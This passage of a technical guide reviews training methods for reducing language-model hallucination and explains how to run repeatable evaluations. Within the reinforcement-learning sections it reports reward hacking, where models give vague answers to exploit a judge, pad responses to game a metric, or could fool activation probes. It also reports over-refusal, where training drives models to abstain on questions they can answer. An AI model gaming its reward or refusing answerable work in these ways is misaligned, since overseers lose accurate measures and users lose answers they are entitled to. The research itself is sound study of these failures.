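The group can train the model on its own most factual answers. For each prompt, the model writes several responses, and a judge checks their claims to find the best one. This should introduce few unfamiliar facts, because the model wrote the text. It also works for long answers, where sorting whole responses into known and unknown would make little sense.

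With 2,000 prompts, eight responses per prompt and 20 claims per response, the judge must check 320,000 claims. Using GPT-5.6 Terra and one paid search per claim, this costs about $5,300 at the prices given earlier, excluding training and final testing. Since factual precision favours short responses, the selection rule should also require a minimum number of supported claims.

There is less evidence for this recipe than for the other two. Gekhman and colleagues mention related work by Lin and colleagues (2024), who also trained on a model's own answers. A new study should include a control that trains on a randomly chosen response from the model. If the control does equally well, the benefit comes from avoiding unfamiliar text, and the group can skip judging the responses.

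**"I don't know" labels.** *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known use of these labels. The model answers each training question once, and a program compares the reply with the reference. The main version keeps the correct answer in every example and adds a statement of confidence. If the model answered "1902" to the Tornvall question, it would train on "1905" followed by "I am unsure". The model still learns the unfamiliar date, which may cause the same forgetting as ordinary SFT. A second version replaces the answer with an expression of uncertainty.

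On questions with false premises or invented concepts, R-Tuning refused 87–99% of the time, compared with 1–35% for ordinary SFT, but a model that refused everything would score 100%. On ordinary questions, Zhang and colleagues calculate R-Tuning's accuracy only over the questions it answered, so unnecessary refusals don't lower it. They also report average precision, which is higher when a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. R-Tuning beat ordinary SFT on average precision in 10 of 12 comparisons, but this measure doesn't show how many answerable questions the model refuses. The main experiments use short-answer and multiple-choice questions, and their tables don't report the spread between seeds.

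The *KARL* results show how common unnecessary refusals can be. Gao and colleagues used a version that relabels uncertain questions as "I don't know", so their figures don't describe the original main method. This version reduced both wrong and correct answers everywhere. On ARC-Challenge, Llama's correct answers fell from 81.7% to 10.3%. The share of attempted answers that were wrong fell only from 18.1% to 15.6%, so the model was declining questions almost without regard to whether it knew the answer. On BioASQ that share fell from 44% to 19%, which suggests that the model was much better there at declining questions it would have got wrong.

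Relabelling doesn't always reduce correct answers so much. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to Unknown facts with "I don't know" in a training set that was half Unknown. After full training, the model answered 55.6% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore answered 34% of all questions correctly and 21% incorrectly, compared with 39% and 61% when trained on the original answers. Accuracy on attempted questions also no longer fell with longer training.

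The share of "I don't know" labels and the similarity between training and test questions probably both matter. A group could train with several shares and plot correct answers against wrong ones. It should also include a test in a different format, since Llama's collapse on ARC-Challenge would not have shown up on Natural Questions. For SFT and R-Tuning, *KARL* reports no reasoning tests, no long answers and no spread between seeds, so we can't tell from its tables what else the training changed.

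### Fine-tuning for a specialist field

Companies often fine-tune a model on documents from their own field, expecting it to become more reliable there. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (Li and Liu, 2026) tested this with Mistral-7B and summaries of financial texts. Li and Liu trained one version on 1,000 synthetic examples of financial writing, and trained another further on 500 examples of financial questions and concepts and 2,000 of numerical work. The test had 240 texts, a third of them from real company filings.

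The starting checkpoint put invented sums of money into 5.4% of its summaries. This rose to 82.5% after training on financial writing, and to 90.8% with the additional data (the abstract gives 98%). When the source contained no absolute figures, the trained models invented a sum in at least 90% of cases, compared with 0.8% for the starting checkpoint. Certain phrases, such as "USD 3.3 billion", recurred in summaries of unrelated texts. The models had apparently learned to include such a sum in financial summaries regardless of the source.

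With 240 texts, the sampling error on 82.5% is about five points either way, so chance in the choice of texts can't explain the 77-point rise. The study supports the conclusion that this training made this model much worse at staying within its source. It doesn't show that financial fine-tuning generally has this effect, because these particular synthetic examples could be the cause.

Li and Liu also conclude that teaching numerical skills increases hallucination, but their comparison is too weak to show that the numerical examples are the cause. To rule out the larger amount of data as the cause, they trained another version on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone, and its hallucination rate was 64.6%. However, that version often repeated one sentence until it ran out of space, leaving less room for invented figures.

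A group preparing data for its own field can look for this problem before training. A program can check whether each number in an example response appears in the source text or can be calculated from it. The group can then correct the examples that fail and add some in which neither the source nor the summary contains numbers.

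## What preference training and reinforcement learning do to hallucination

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on good responses but provides no signal about which of its own responses were false. Preference training and reinforcement learning can provide that signal if the comparison or reward depends on factual accuracy. If it depends on something else, such as how complete a response looks, training can increase hallucination.

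### How preferences can favour a false answer

Annotators who don't check facts may prefer a detailed false answer to a short true one. For example, *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) compares a confident, elaborate sentence that names Sydney as Australia's capital with a reply that just says "Canberra".

Reward models usually turn such choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula,

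P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

If 60% of annotators prefer the Sydney reply, the formula fits best when that reply's reward exceeds the Canberra reply's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The reward doesn't show whether annotators chose the reply for its detail, tone or accuracy.

DPO has no reward model, but it learns from the same choices. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, it minimizes

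−log σ(β · m), where m = log[π(w)/π(l)] − log[π₀(w)/π₀(l)].

Here π gives the probabilities of the model in training and π₀ those of the starting checkpoint, so m measures how much training has raised the probability of w relative to the other response. A larger β keeps the model closer to the starting checkpoint. If w is false and the other response is true, DPO makes the false response more likely relative to the true one.

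Chaduvula and colleagues trained seven open models on preference pairs with plain DPO. GPT-4o-mini scored each model's test responses for factuality from 0 to 10, and a score below 5 counted as a hallucination. The hallucination rate rose in five of the seven models. The published rates are all multiples of 0.2 percentage points, which suggests about 500 test prompts. The smallest rise would then be only four responses, which could be chance. The largest rise, from 18.2% to 23.8%, is harder to attribute to chance.

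### Preference pairs that put facts first

Their remedy, F-DPO, labels every response as factual or hallucinated. If annotators preferred a hallucinated response to a factual one, F-DPO swaps the two. For each pair with one factual and one hallucinated response, it also replaces m with m − λ, where λ is usually 100.

Subtracting λ matters because DPO's updates from a pair shrink once the model clearly favours the better response. Their size is proportional to σ(−βm). With β = 0.1, a common choice, this factor falls to about 5% of its maximum when m reaches 30. With λ = 100, it is still above 99% at the same m, so training continues to separate the true response from the false one.

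The table shows hallucination rates on the team's own test and on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general instructions that was not a source of training data.

| | Own test: start | Own test: plain DPO | Own test: F-DPO | AlpacaEval: start | AlpacaEval: F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
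| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% | 4.4% | 4.5% |

F-DPO beat plain DPO on every model in the team's own test, although it left Gemma-2-2B worse than its starting checkpoint. On Qwen3-8B, subtracting λ accounted for most of the gain. Plain DPO's hallucination rate on that model was 30.2%. Swapping labels alone lowered it to 28.0%, and subtracting λ alone lowered it to 15.0%.

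The gains on AlpacaEval were much smaller. Qwen3-8B, which improved fivefold on the team's own test, went from about 14 hallucinated responses to about 24 on AlpacaEval. Its starting checkpoint had scored only 4.8 out of 10 for helpfulness on the team's test, compared with 8.2 on AlpacaEval. Training may therefore have fixed a problem with how the model responded to the team's prompts, rather than improved its knowledge.

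GPT-4o-mini also labelled the training data, so it was not a held-out judge, and its factuality scores reflected more than accuracy. In one published example, a response that went along with a request to break an agency's encryption got 1 out of 10 for factuality because the request was illegal, while a refusal got 9. Some of the measured fall in hallucination may therefore be a rise in refusals. The team reports a correlation of 0.8 between GPT-4o-mini's scores and human ratings on a sample of outputs.

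A small group could feasibly use F-DPO. Chaduvula and colleagues used 45,000 preference pairs and at most four GPUs, with the models compressed to four bits per parameter. For Qwen2.5-14B, training on half the pairs gave the same hallucination rate as training on all of them. The researchers repeated the training with three seeds only for the 1-billion-parameter model. Its hallucination rate was 29.2% with F-DPO and 41.3% with plain DPO, with standard errors below one percentage point.

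### GRPO step by step

Reinforcement learning scores responses that the model writes during training, so the reward can correct the model's current mistakes. The studies in the next three subsections mainly use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which works as follows.

1. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, usually eight.
2. A checker gives each response i a reward rᵢ.
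3. The program turns each reward into an advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean)/(standard deviation), using the mean and standard deviation of the group.
4. Training makes the tokens of responses with positive advantages more likely and those of responses with negative advantages less likely. For each token it maximizes min(w · A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A), where w is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. With ε = 0.2, raising a token's probability by more than 20% in one round brings no further benefit.
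5. A penalty discourages drift from the starting checkpoint. It is β · (q − log q − 1), where q is the starting checkpoint's probability divided by the current model's. The part in brackets is 0 if the probability has not changed, 0.19 if it has doubled and 0.31 if it has halved.
6. The updated model writes new responses, and the cycle repeats.

Older methods train a second model, often as large as the first, to estimate the score a response is likely to get. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves memory.

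Suppose we sample two groups of eight responses from a model to a question about Elsa Tornvall. Group A has one correct answer, two abstentions and five wrong answers. Group B has two abstentions and six wrong answers. The table shows the advantages that four reward schemes would produce for correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers, in that order.

| Reward | Points | Advantages in group A | Advantages in group B |
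|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 / 0 / 0 | 2.65 / −0.38 / −0.38 | none / 0 / 0 |
| Three-valued | 1 / 0 / −1 | 2.12 / 0.71 / −0.71 | none / 1.73 / −0.58 |
| Whole-response | 1 / 1 / 0 | 1.29 / 1.29 / −0.77 | none / 1.73 / −0.58 |
| KARL | 1 / −1 / −1 in group A; abstaining earns 1 in group B | 2.65 / −0.38 / −0.38 | none / 1.73 / −0.58 |

The correctness-only reward treats an abstention like a wrong answer, as most tests do. The three-valued reward, used in the TruthRL method, is the net score applied to one answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

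The whole-response reward gives 1 to any response without a false statement, so a model that abstained on every question would get full marks. Only the penalty for drift and the model's existing tendency to answer keep it answering. In theory, the penalty keeps responses that earn the same reward in their original proportions. Suppose the starting checkpoint answers a question correctly 60% of the time, answers wrongly 35% of the time and abstains 5% of the time. Removing the wrong answers leaves 92% correct answers and 8% abstentions. If the shares are instead 2%, 93% and 5%, removing the wrong answers leaves 29% correct answers and 71% abstentions. Real training doesn't reach this ideal, but the calculation explains why the model should abstain more on questions it usually gets wrong.

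Group B has the same advantages under every reward that ranks abstaining above a wrong answer, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between the two rewards. Deducting 9 points for a wrong answer instead of 1 would not change them. The size of the penalty affects training only through groups that also contain a correct answer.

### When abstention takes over

Gao and colleagues found that groups like B, which contain only wrong answers and abstentions, can push a model into abstaining on everything. These were the most common of the groups that affected abstention, and each one made abstaining more likely. In the worst case, with 64 questions per update, the three-valued reward quickly drove Llama 3.1 8B to 100% abstention. All eight responses to each question then earned the same reward, so every advantage was zero and the model stopped learning.

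KARL, the paper's own method, rewards abstention only when none of the eight responses is correct. In the first stage of training, half the questions use KARL's reward and half use the correctness-only reward, so that the model keeps trying to answer. In the second stage, all questions use KARL's reward. The next table compares the methods on Natural Questions, the source of the training data, and on TriviaQA, which was not used for training. Each cell gives the percentages correct, abstained and wrong. The DPO arm, called RLKF, uses preference pairs built from answers sampled repeatedly from the starting checkpoint.

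| | Llama, Natural Questions | Llama, TriviaQA | Qwen 2.5 7B, Natural Questions | Qwen 2.5 7B, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 71.6 / 1.3 / 27.1 | 23.0 / 32.5 / 44.5 | 49.7 / 17.0 / 33.3 |
| SFT on reference answers | 40.0 / 0.0 / 60.0 | 70.2 / 0.0 / 29.8 | 30.1 / 0.0 / 69.9 | 60.3 / 0.0 / 39.7 |
| DPO | 28.7 / 30.7 / 40.6 | 57.6 / 23.2 / 19.2 | 24.9 / 43.2 / 31.9 | 41.7 / 1.7 / 56.6 |
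| Correctness-only reward | 56.3 / 0.0 / 43.7 | 76.8 / 0.0 / 23.2 | 37.0 / 0.0 / 63.0 | 64.2 / 0.0 / 35.8 |
| Three-valued reward | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 | 61.4 / 32.3 / 6.3 | 11.9 / 83.0 / 5.1 | 39.2 / 52.2 / 8.6 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7 | 67.9 / 23.5 / 8.6 | 26.3 / 49.5 / 24.2 | 51.7 / 30.9 / 17.4 |

Both models stopped abstaining after training with the correctness-only reward. On Natural Questions, Llama had rarely abstained before, so its wrong-answer rate fell as it got more questions right. Qwen had abstained on a third of the questions, and its wrong-answer rate rose by 18.5 points. The same reward can therefore reduce or increase hallucination, depending on how often the model abstained before this training.

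The choice between KARL and the three-valued reward depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses one point, KARL has the higher net score in seven of the study's eight comparisons, which cover two models and four test sets. If it loses three points, the three-valued reward scores higher in six of the eight. Gao and colleagues rank the methods by a "reliability" score, which also puts KARL ahead in seven of the eight but doesn't correspond to a fixed penalty for a wrong answer.

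KARL's results are also sensitive to the training setup. When the first stage used the correctness-only reward alone, the model stopped abstaining. The second stage couldn't reverse this, because a reward can only strengthen responses that the model still produces. When Llama was trained on questions it already answered correctly about 90% of the time, it abstained on 0.5% of test questions and answered 51% wrongly. Cutting the group from eight responses to four lowered correct answers from 42.7% to 32.2%. If a model gets a question right one time in five, a group of four includes a correct answer only 59% of the time, against 83% for a group of eight. Smaller groups therefore more often reward the model for abstaining on questions it can answer.

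The three-valued reward also lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Llama's share of correct answers fell from 64.3% to 53.4%, largely because the trained model abstained on 28% of the tasks. With KARL, the share fell only to 62.5%.

Models also learned to exploit the judge. When a language model sorted responses into correct, wrong and abstained, training produced vague answers that the judge could count as correct if they contained the right answer and as abstentions if they didn't. Gao and colleagues therefore search each response for phrases such as "I don't know" before passing it to the judge. But this search can count a prediction as an abstention. In one of their examples, the response says that a chicken population "would likely increase" and is counted as an abstention because it adds that the model doesn't know the exact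 outcome. The same 70-billion-parameter judge gave the training rewards and the final grades, so the gains might be smaller under a judge not used in training.

### Rewarding a whole response

KARL and the three-valued reward need questions with one known answer. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) use the whole-response reward for long answers as well. They took prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real users' conversations, and saved up to ten relevant web pages for each prompt. During training, a program picks the eight most relevant passages from those pages, and Qwen3-32B compares the response with them. The reward is 0 if Qwen3-32B finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise.

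Their other arms start from the same checkpoints, the reasoning models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B. For SFT, the model wrote eight responses to each prompt and trained on the one with the highest share of supported claims, measured with a version of VeriScore. For DPO, each pair of responses had the largest available gap in that share and differed in length by less than 10%. Two further arms used GRPO with other rewards, one with a language model's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10 and the other with the VeriScore share.

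The first two columns of the table give the percentage of unsupported claims in long answers, with one set about people and the other about mostly obscure subjects. The next two give the percentage of all short questions that the model answered wrong when the prompt told it to say "I don't know" if uncertain. PopQA covers facts about people and things, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. Lower is better in the first four columns, and higher is better in the last two.

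| | Biography | WildHallucination | PopQA | GPQA | AlpacaEval | Average of ten utility tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B** | 76.2 | 47.6 | 71.2 | 50.0 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| SFT | 75.3 | 46.5 | 70.4 | 50.0 | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO | 66.9 | 39.8 | 65.2 | 49.1 | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Quality reward | 80.4 | 50.3 | 68.8 | 48.0 | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore reward | 51.7 | 29.5 | 43.6 | 41.1 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
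| Whole-response reward | 45.8 | 29.2 | 26.8 | 28.3 | 53.9 | 62.2 |
| **Qwen3-4B** | 81.9 | 50.5 | 82.2 | 55.1 | 41.7 | 58.7 |
| SFT | 78.9 | 48.7 | 83.8 | 54.7 | 41.2 | 57.4 |
| DPO | 73.4 | 43.9 | 82.6 | 54.5 | 39.6 | 58.1 |
| Quality reward | 82.6 | 53.7 | 80.4 | 54.0 | 42.3 | 56.7 |
| VeriScore reward | 61.1 | 32.6 | 73.0 | 51.3 | 38.4 | 57.5 |
| Whole-response reward | 46.5 | 28.9 | 46.6 | 37.3 | 43.0 | 58.2 |

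The 8B model's error rate, averaged over the two long-answer tests, was 61.9% before training. It was 60.9% after SFT, 53.4% after DPO, 40.6% with the VeriScore reward and 37.5% with the whole-response reward. The quality reward raised the error rate to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised a response's quality rating by only 0.1, so a model could gain far more by adding detail than by getting facts right.

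Chen and colleagues report one figure for each arm, with no seeds or confidence intervals. The gap of about three points between the VeriScore and whole-response rewards on the 8B model's long answers could be due to chance variation between training runs, though the 17-point gap on PopQA is unlikely to be. The final judges, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, were not used to give rewards during training, which makes these results more trustworthy than those for F-DPO or KARL.

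### Selective silence

Their abstract reports 44.4% fewer incorrect answers on PopQA, but the rate of incorrect answers fell by 44.4 percentage points, which is a relative fall of 62%. Readers can also calculate from the published rates what replaced the incorrect answers.

| Qwen3-8B | PopQA before | PopQA after | GPQA before | GPQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.4% | 18.0% | 48.8% | 44.2% |
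| Abstained | 8.4% | 55.2% | 1.2% | 27.5% |
| Wrong | 71.2% | 26.8% | 50.0% | 28.3% |

On PopQA, abstentions rose by 47 points, wrong answers fell by 44 and correct answers fell by 2. The model learned to abstain selectively. If the extra abstentions had been spread randomly across the questions it used to attempt, correct answers would have dropped to about 10%.

The model didn't learn new facts, and it probably didn't forget much. When the prompt required it to answer every question, its accuracy went from 20.2% before training to 20.6% after on PopQA, and from 48.2% to 48.8% on GPQA.

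Long answers changed in a similar way. The average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The trained model therefore has a higher F1 at K for any plausible K.

However, the reward favours short responses, because every extra claim is another chance to lose it. In a test of the drift penalty, β = 0.001 led to brief, uninformative answers and a lower AlpacaEval score, while β = 0.003 prevented this. The main runs used 0.003 for the 4B model but 0.001 for the 8B model, so a group can't simply copy the value from another model.

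The VeriScore reward had a different weakness. Models learned to add true but irrelevant statements and to replace specific details with safe generalities. The 8B model's AlpacaEval score fell from 54.7 to 42.2. Turning the VeriScore share into a yes-or-no reward didn't solve the problem, and neither did asking Qwen3-32B to rate the whole response from 0 to 10. Combining a whole-response check with a yes-or-no reward worked better than using either alone.

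A model could exploit the reward by making up details that can't be checked, since a made-up detail gets the full reward if none of the eight passages contradicts it. The final tests counted unsupported claims as errors and still showed a large improvement, so the 8B and 4B models don't seem to have done this much. They might do it more with longer training, or with prompts about subjects that have little coverage on the web.

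The utility results need some caution because Chen and colleagues also used the utility tests to decide when to stop training, ending it if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any test. Scores used to choose a checkpoint are likely to be slightly better than scores on fresh tests. The rule also wasn't applied evenly. The VeriScore arm stopped training at 1,000 steps, half the usual number, but its AlpacaEval score had fallen by 23% by then.

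### Training for reasoning

Many models now learn mathematics and code through reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) reports that such models hallucinate more. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, DeepSeek-V3 answered 53.0% of the questions truthfully, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answered 45.2% truthfully. In a test where models judged which answers were factually correct, accuracy fell from 70.6% to 51.8%.

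Some differences were far larger. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 36.7% on TruthfulQA, and a 7B Qwen model trained to reason like R1 scored 6.9%. But the second model learned by imitating 800,000 examples based on R1's output, which is SFT, not reinforcement learning. The study compares released models that differ in several ways, so it can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effects of long reasoning or imitation.

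Li and Ng offer a theoretical explanation. With a correctness-only reward, a model that is right 1% of the time gets no correct answer in 92% of groups of eight sampled answers, and learns nothing from those groups. When it succeeds, the update is large and erratic. The model must also keep trying varied answers to find a correct one, and it can get stuck repeating one wrong answer. These arguments explain why learning is slow and unstable on hard questions, but they don't establish that hallucination must rise, because a model stuck on a wrong answer may have been wrong just as often before training.

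Their remedy, FSPO, scores each sentence of the reasoning as well as the final answer. HHEM, the small verifier from Vectara, gives a sentence 1 if the evidence supports it, 0 if the evidence doesn't settle it and −1 if the evidence contradicts it. The reward for a response is

R = (1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0) + the average sentence score.

The program also reverses the sign of the advantage for the tokens of a false sentence in a good response, or a supported sentence in a bad one. This trains the model against a false step even when the response reaches the right answer. After training on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems, the Qwen2.5-7B base model's score rose from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA and from 65.2% to 89.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A version of GRPO that scored only final answers did worse on both hallucination and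 mathematics. Training on more than 2,000 factual questions brought no further gain.

### What the reward costs

Every response in training needs a reward. Chen and colleagues used 16 prompts per step, eight responses per prompt and typically 2,000 steps, for a total of 256,000 responses. At the earlier estimate of 13 cents per response, using GPT-5.6 Terra to extract and judge the claims would cost about $34,000 for one training run, even without search fees.

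The whole-response reward needs only one call. If the judge reads 5,000 tokens and writes 100, the same run costs about $2,900 with Terra and $290 with Luna. Chen and colleagues avoided API fees by running four copies of Qwen3-32B on eight H100 GPUs, which is still more than many small groups have. They report that their reward was two to four times faster than VeriScore. KARL also used eight data-centre GPUs, even though its answers were at most 64 tokens long.

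A cheaper reward can come from the model's own activations. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, fitted probes to Gemma 3 12B using labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. One pair of probes finds factual claims and estimates whether each is a hallucination. The model then keeps, retracts or corrects each suspect claim, and another pair of probes scores the result. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 using Gemini. The $3,800 excludes the cost of labelling the data for the probes.

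Of the headline 58% reduction in hallucinations, only 10 points come from the trained model writing fewer false claims unaided. Another 35 come from inserting corrections into the text as the model writes, which leads it to make fewer false claims afterwards, and 13 come from the corrections themselves. The full system also generates 32 possible corrections for each suspect claim and uses the probes to choose one. The same monitoring and inserted corrections reduced hallucinations by roughly 31% in the untrained model, so a fair test of the training has to include that control.

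The 10-point improvement is still interesting because the model made almost as many claims per answer as before training (63.4, compared with 63.6). Most utility scores barely changed, though accuracy on MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. A model might learn to produce activations that fool the probes, and Prasad and colleagues guard against this by reading the activations of a frozen copy of the starting checkpoint. Gemini supplied both the probes' labels and the final grades, so the result would be stronger with a judge that wasn't used in training.

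### Why the order of methods changes

Which method works best depends on whether the training data or reward encourages abstention, on the starting checkpoint, and on the penalty for a wrong answer. The evidence doesn't support a fixed ranking from SFT as the worst to reinforcement learning as the best.

The clearest case for that order comes from three of the arms that Chen and colleagues trained. SFT, DPO and one GRPO arm all used VeriScore to measure factuality, and on the 8B model's long answers SFT reduced errors least and GRPO most. But the arms received different amounts of training. SFT used one selected response per prompt for a single pass, while 1,000 steps of GRPO used 128,000 newly generated responses. SFT also had no examples specifically meant to teach abstention, which puts it at a disadvantage on short questions.

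Chaduvula and colleagues found a similar order on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions. Qwen2.5-14B chose the true answer 50.0% of the time before training, 39.3% after SFT on responses labelled as factual, 47.2% after plain DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. These scores depend on which of the supplied answers the model assigns the highest probability, so they don't measure how often it would state a falsehood when writing its own answers.

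DPO did not reliably beat SFT in the KARL comparison. In three of eight cases, it gave more wrong answers than SFT on reference answers did. The worst case was Llama on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, where 39.9% of its answers were wrong after DPO, compared with 22.4% after SFT and 18.0% before any training. The DPO pairs came from Natural Questions, and what the model learned from them did not transfer to the multiple-choice format.

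SFT can also match reinforcement learning when its data include "I don't know". On Qwen, R-Tuning gave fewer wrong answers than the three-valued reward on all four test sets. It also gave fewer correct ones, but the net scores were within three points of each other on three of the sets:

| Net score | Qwen, R-Tuning | Qwen, three-valued reward | Llama, R-Tuning | Llama, three-valued reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
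| Natural Questions | 6.0 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 23.4 |
| TriviaQA | 30.9 | 30.6 | 46.7 | 55.1 |
| BioASQ | 20.6 | 18.2 | 21.4 | 35.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 50.2 | 75.4 | 8.4 | 61.9 |

On Llama, reinforcement learning did far better in every comparison. A group that tested only Qwen on factual questions might conclude that the method that needs less compute was good enough, while a group that tested only Llama would conclude that it wasn't.

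## Running a comparison that others can repeat

The ranking of training methods changes from one model to another, so a group has to compare them on its own model. Others can check that comparison only if they know exactly how the group ran it, and published evaluations often leave out much of this detail.

### Settings missing from published results

A model can score differently on the same test depending on the software that runs the test. Batzner and colleagues note that LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on MMLU in one report and 48.8 in another because the two used different evaluation harnesses, the programs that put the questions to the model and score its answers. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, scores from nominally identical evaluations can differ by as much as 20 percentage points, which is larger than most of the training effects a small group could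 hope to find.

Readers often can't find the cause of such a gap because the settings weren't reported. Batzner and colleagues collected results in 31 formats. On average across the formats, only 23% of results stated the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its tokens. The same share stated the maximum response length, and 27% named the platform that ran the model.

Compute limits are also poorly documented. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 61 papers, system cards, leaderboards and other sources that reported results on difficult tests of ability. They found no token budget in 42 of them and no mention of the number of attempts per task in 34. In their own experiments, which let models submit several answers, the effect of a larger token budget varied by test. Raising the budget from 64,000 to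 5 million tokens added about 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam, while raising it from 16,000 to 10 million added 0.3 points on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations.

None of these tests was designed to measure hallucination, but a token limit can distort a hallucination test too. Suppose the starting checkpoint writes long biographies and runs out of tokens partway through, while the trained model finishes within the limit. If the starting checkpoint tends to make its worst claims near the end, the limit cuts them off and makes training look less useful than it was. A group should set the limit high enough that almost every response finishes, and report how many didn't.

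Full documentation doesn't guarantee that a rerun will match the original results. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 tests from the HELM collection and compared each answer's score with the official record. On one test, the same selection procedure picked different questions because the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows. On another, the official responses from a model called Pythia were empty and scored zero, while the new ones contained text. Comparing only the total scores would not have shown why the results differed.

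Researchers should run every arm through the same harness with the same settings file, and save each response before any program trims or reformats it. The settings file should list the software versions, exact prompts, temperature, token limit, reasoning setting and number of responses per prompt. Before the main test, someone who didn't write the code should follow the written instructions on another machine and run 50 questions through the model. Any disagreement in the results is much easier to fix then.

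### Answers and evidence that change

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a test in which the British fact-checking charity put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026. Its staff annotated the responses to 22 questions. Many answers were accurate throughout, but some changed from day to day. One question was when England last won a major football trophy. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won the European title. Several chatbots gave that answer on some days and 2022 on others, according to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*.

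Daily repeats can't show whether a changed answer came from random sampling, different search results or an unannounced update. All three can mislead a group that tests its models on different days. If a model answers a question correctly on 70% of days, one test before training and one after will give different results 42% of the time, even if training had no effect. Random changes partly cancel out over many questions, but an update to the model or search engine can push many answers in the same direction.

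A group avoids most of this by downloading an open model and recording the checksum of its parameter file, a short code that changes if the file does. It should also use one version of the software that runs the model, since Batzner and colleagues warn that the same parameters can give different results on different platforms. The group should generate the final responses for all arms within a few days and in random order.

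The judge can change as well, because a company may update or withdraw a commercial model. For the final test, the group should use an open model that it can store as the judge. Judging the same 200 claims on the first and last days of the test will show whether the verdicts have drifted. If they have, the group should find the cause and judge everything again.

Web evidence needs similar treatment. A dated copy of Wikipedia gives every arm the same evidence, and its licence lets the group share the copy, which is rarely possible with news articles or journal papers. The copy won't cover everything, so the group should check it for evidence on the test subjects before settling on the prompts. It should keep some subjects with short entries, because using only well-documented ones would leave out many of the cases where models hallucinate most.

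A judge's accuracy depends heavily on how well the evidence fits the claims. In Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, researchers gave models summaries of articles from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The best setup scored 0.90 on macro F1, an average of F1 over the possible verdicts, compared with 0.27 without the summaries. Fact-checkers wrote those articles to settle disputed claims, so an encyclopedia will probably help a judge less.

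### Separate questions for tuning and testing

*Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) argues that developers can't compare models properly because hallucination benchmarks are closed, hard to repeat and weak on specialist knowledge. It is a position paper and doesn't count how many benchmarks have each fault, but it gives an example of what happens when teams use a public test as a development tool. In 2015, a research team claimed a 10.2% relative improvement over the best previous result in a contest after submitting 200 models to the scoring set, more than all the other entrants combined.

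Suppose 200 variants of a model are no better than the original, but each randomly changes the results on 15% of 500 test questions. If the changes are independent, the best variant will score almost five percentage points higher than the original on average. That advantage would disappear if the variant were tested on new questions.

A group needs separate questions for training, tuning and testing. It should use the tuning questions to choose settings and checkpoints, and use the test questions only once. It should split the questions by subject. If a training question asks for Elsa Tornvall's birth year, no test question should ask about her catalogue, because training may have changed how the model answers anything about her.

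Tuning effort also has to be equal. A method tried with 20 learning rates will tend to beat one tried once with default settings. In the plan below, each trained arm gets four trial configurations, and the prompted control gets four wordings of its instruction.

Norman and colleagues also concluded from a case study of 64 questions that hallucination measures lack validity unless specialists are involved from the beginning. A political practitioner helped write the questions about voting procedures, while the researchers wrote the medical ones themselves and a physician supplied diagnoses afterwards. One specialist in each field is little evidence for a general rule, but having a specialist review the questions before anyone trains on them takes little effort.

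### Two controls and six trained arms

In *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Gumaan (2025) recommends comparing models with and without mitigation. A two-arm comparison can't show which part of the training helped, so the design below has eight arms.

| Arm | What it uses | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| Plain control | Starting checkpoint, ordinary prompt | How often the model hallucinates by default |
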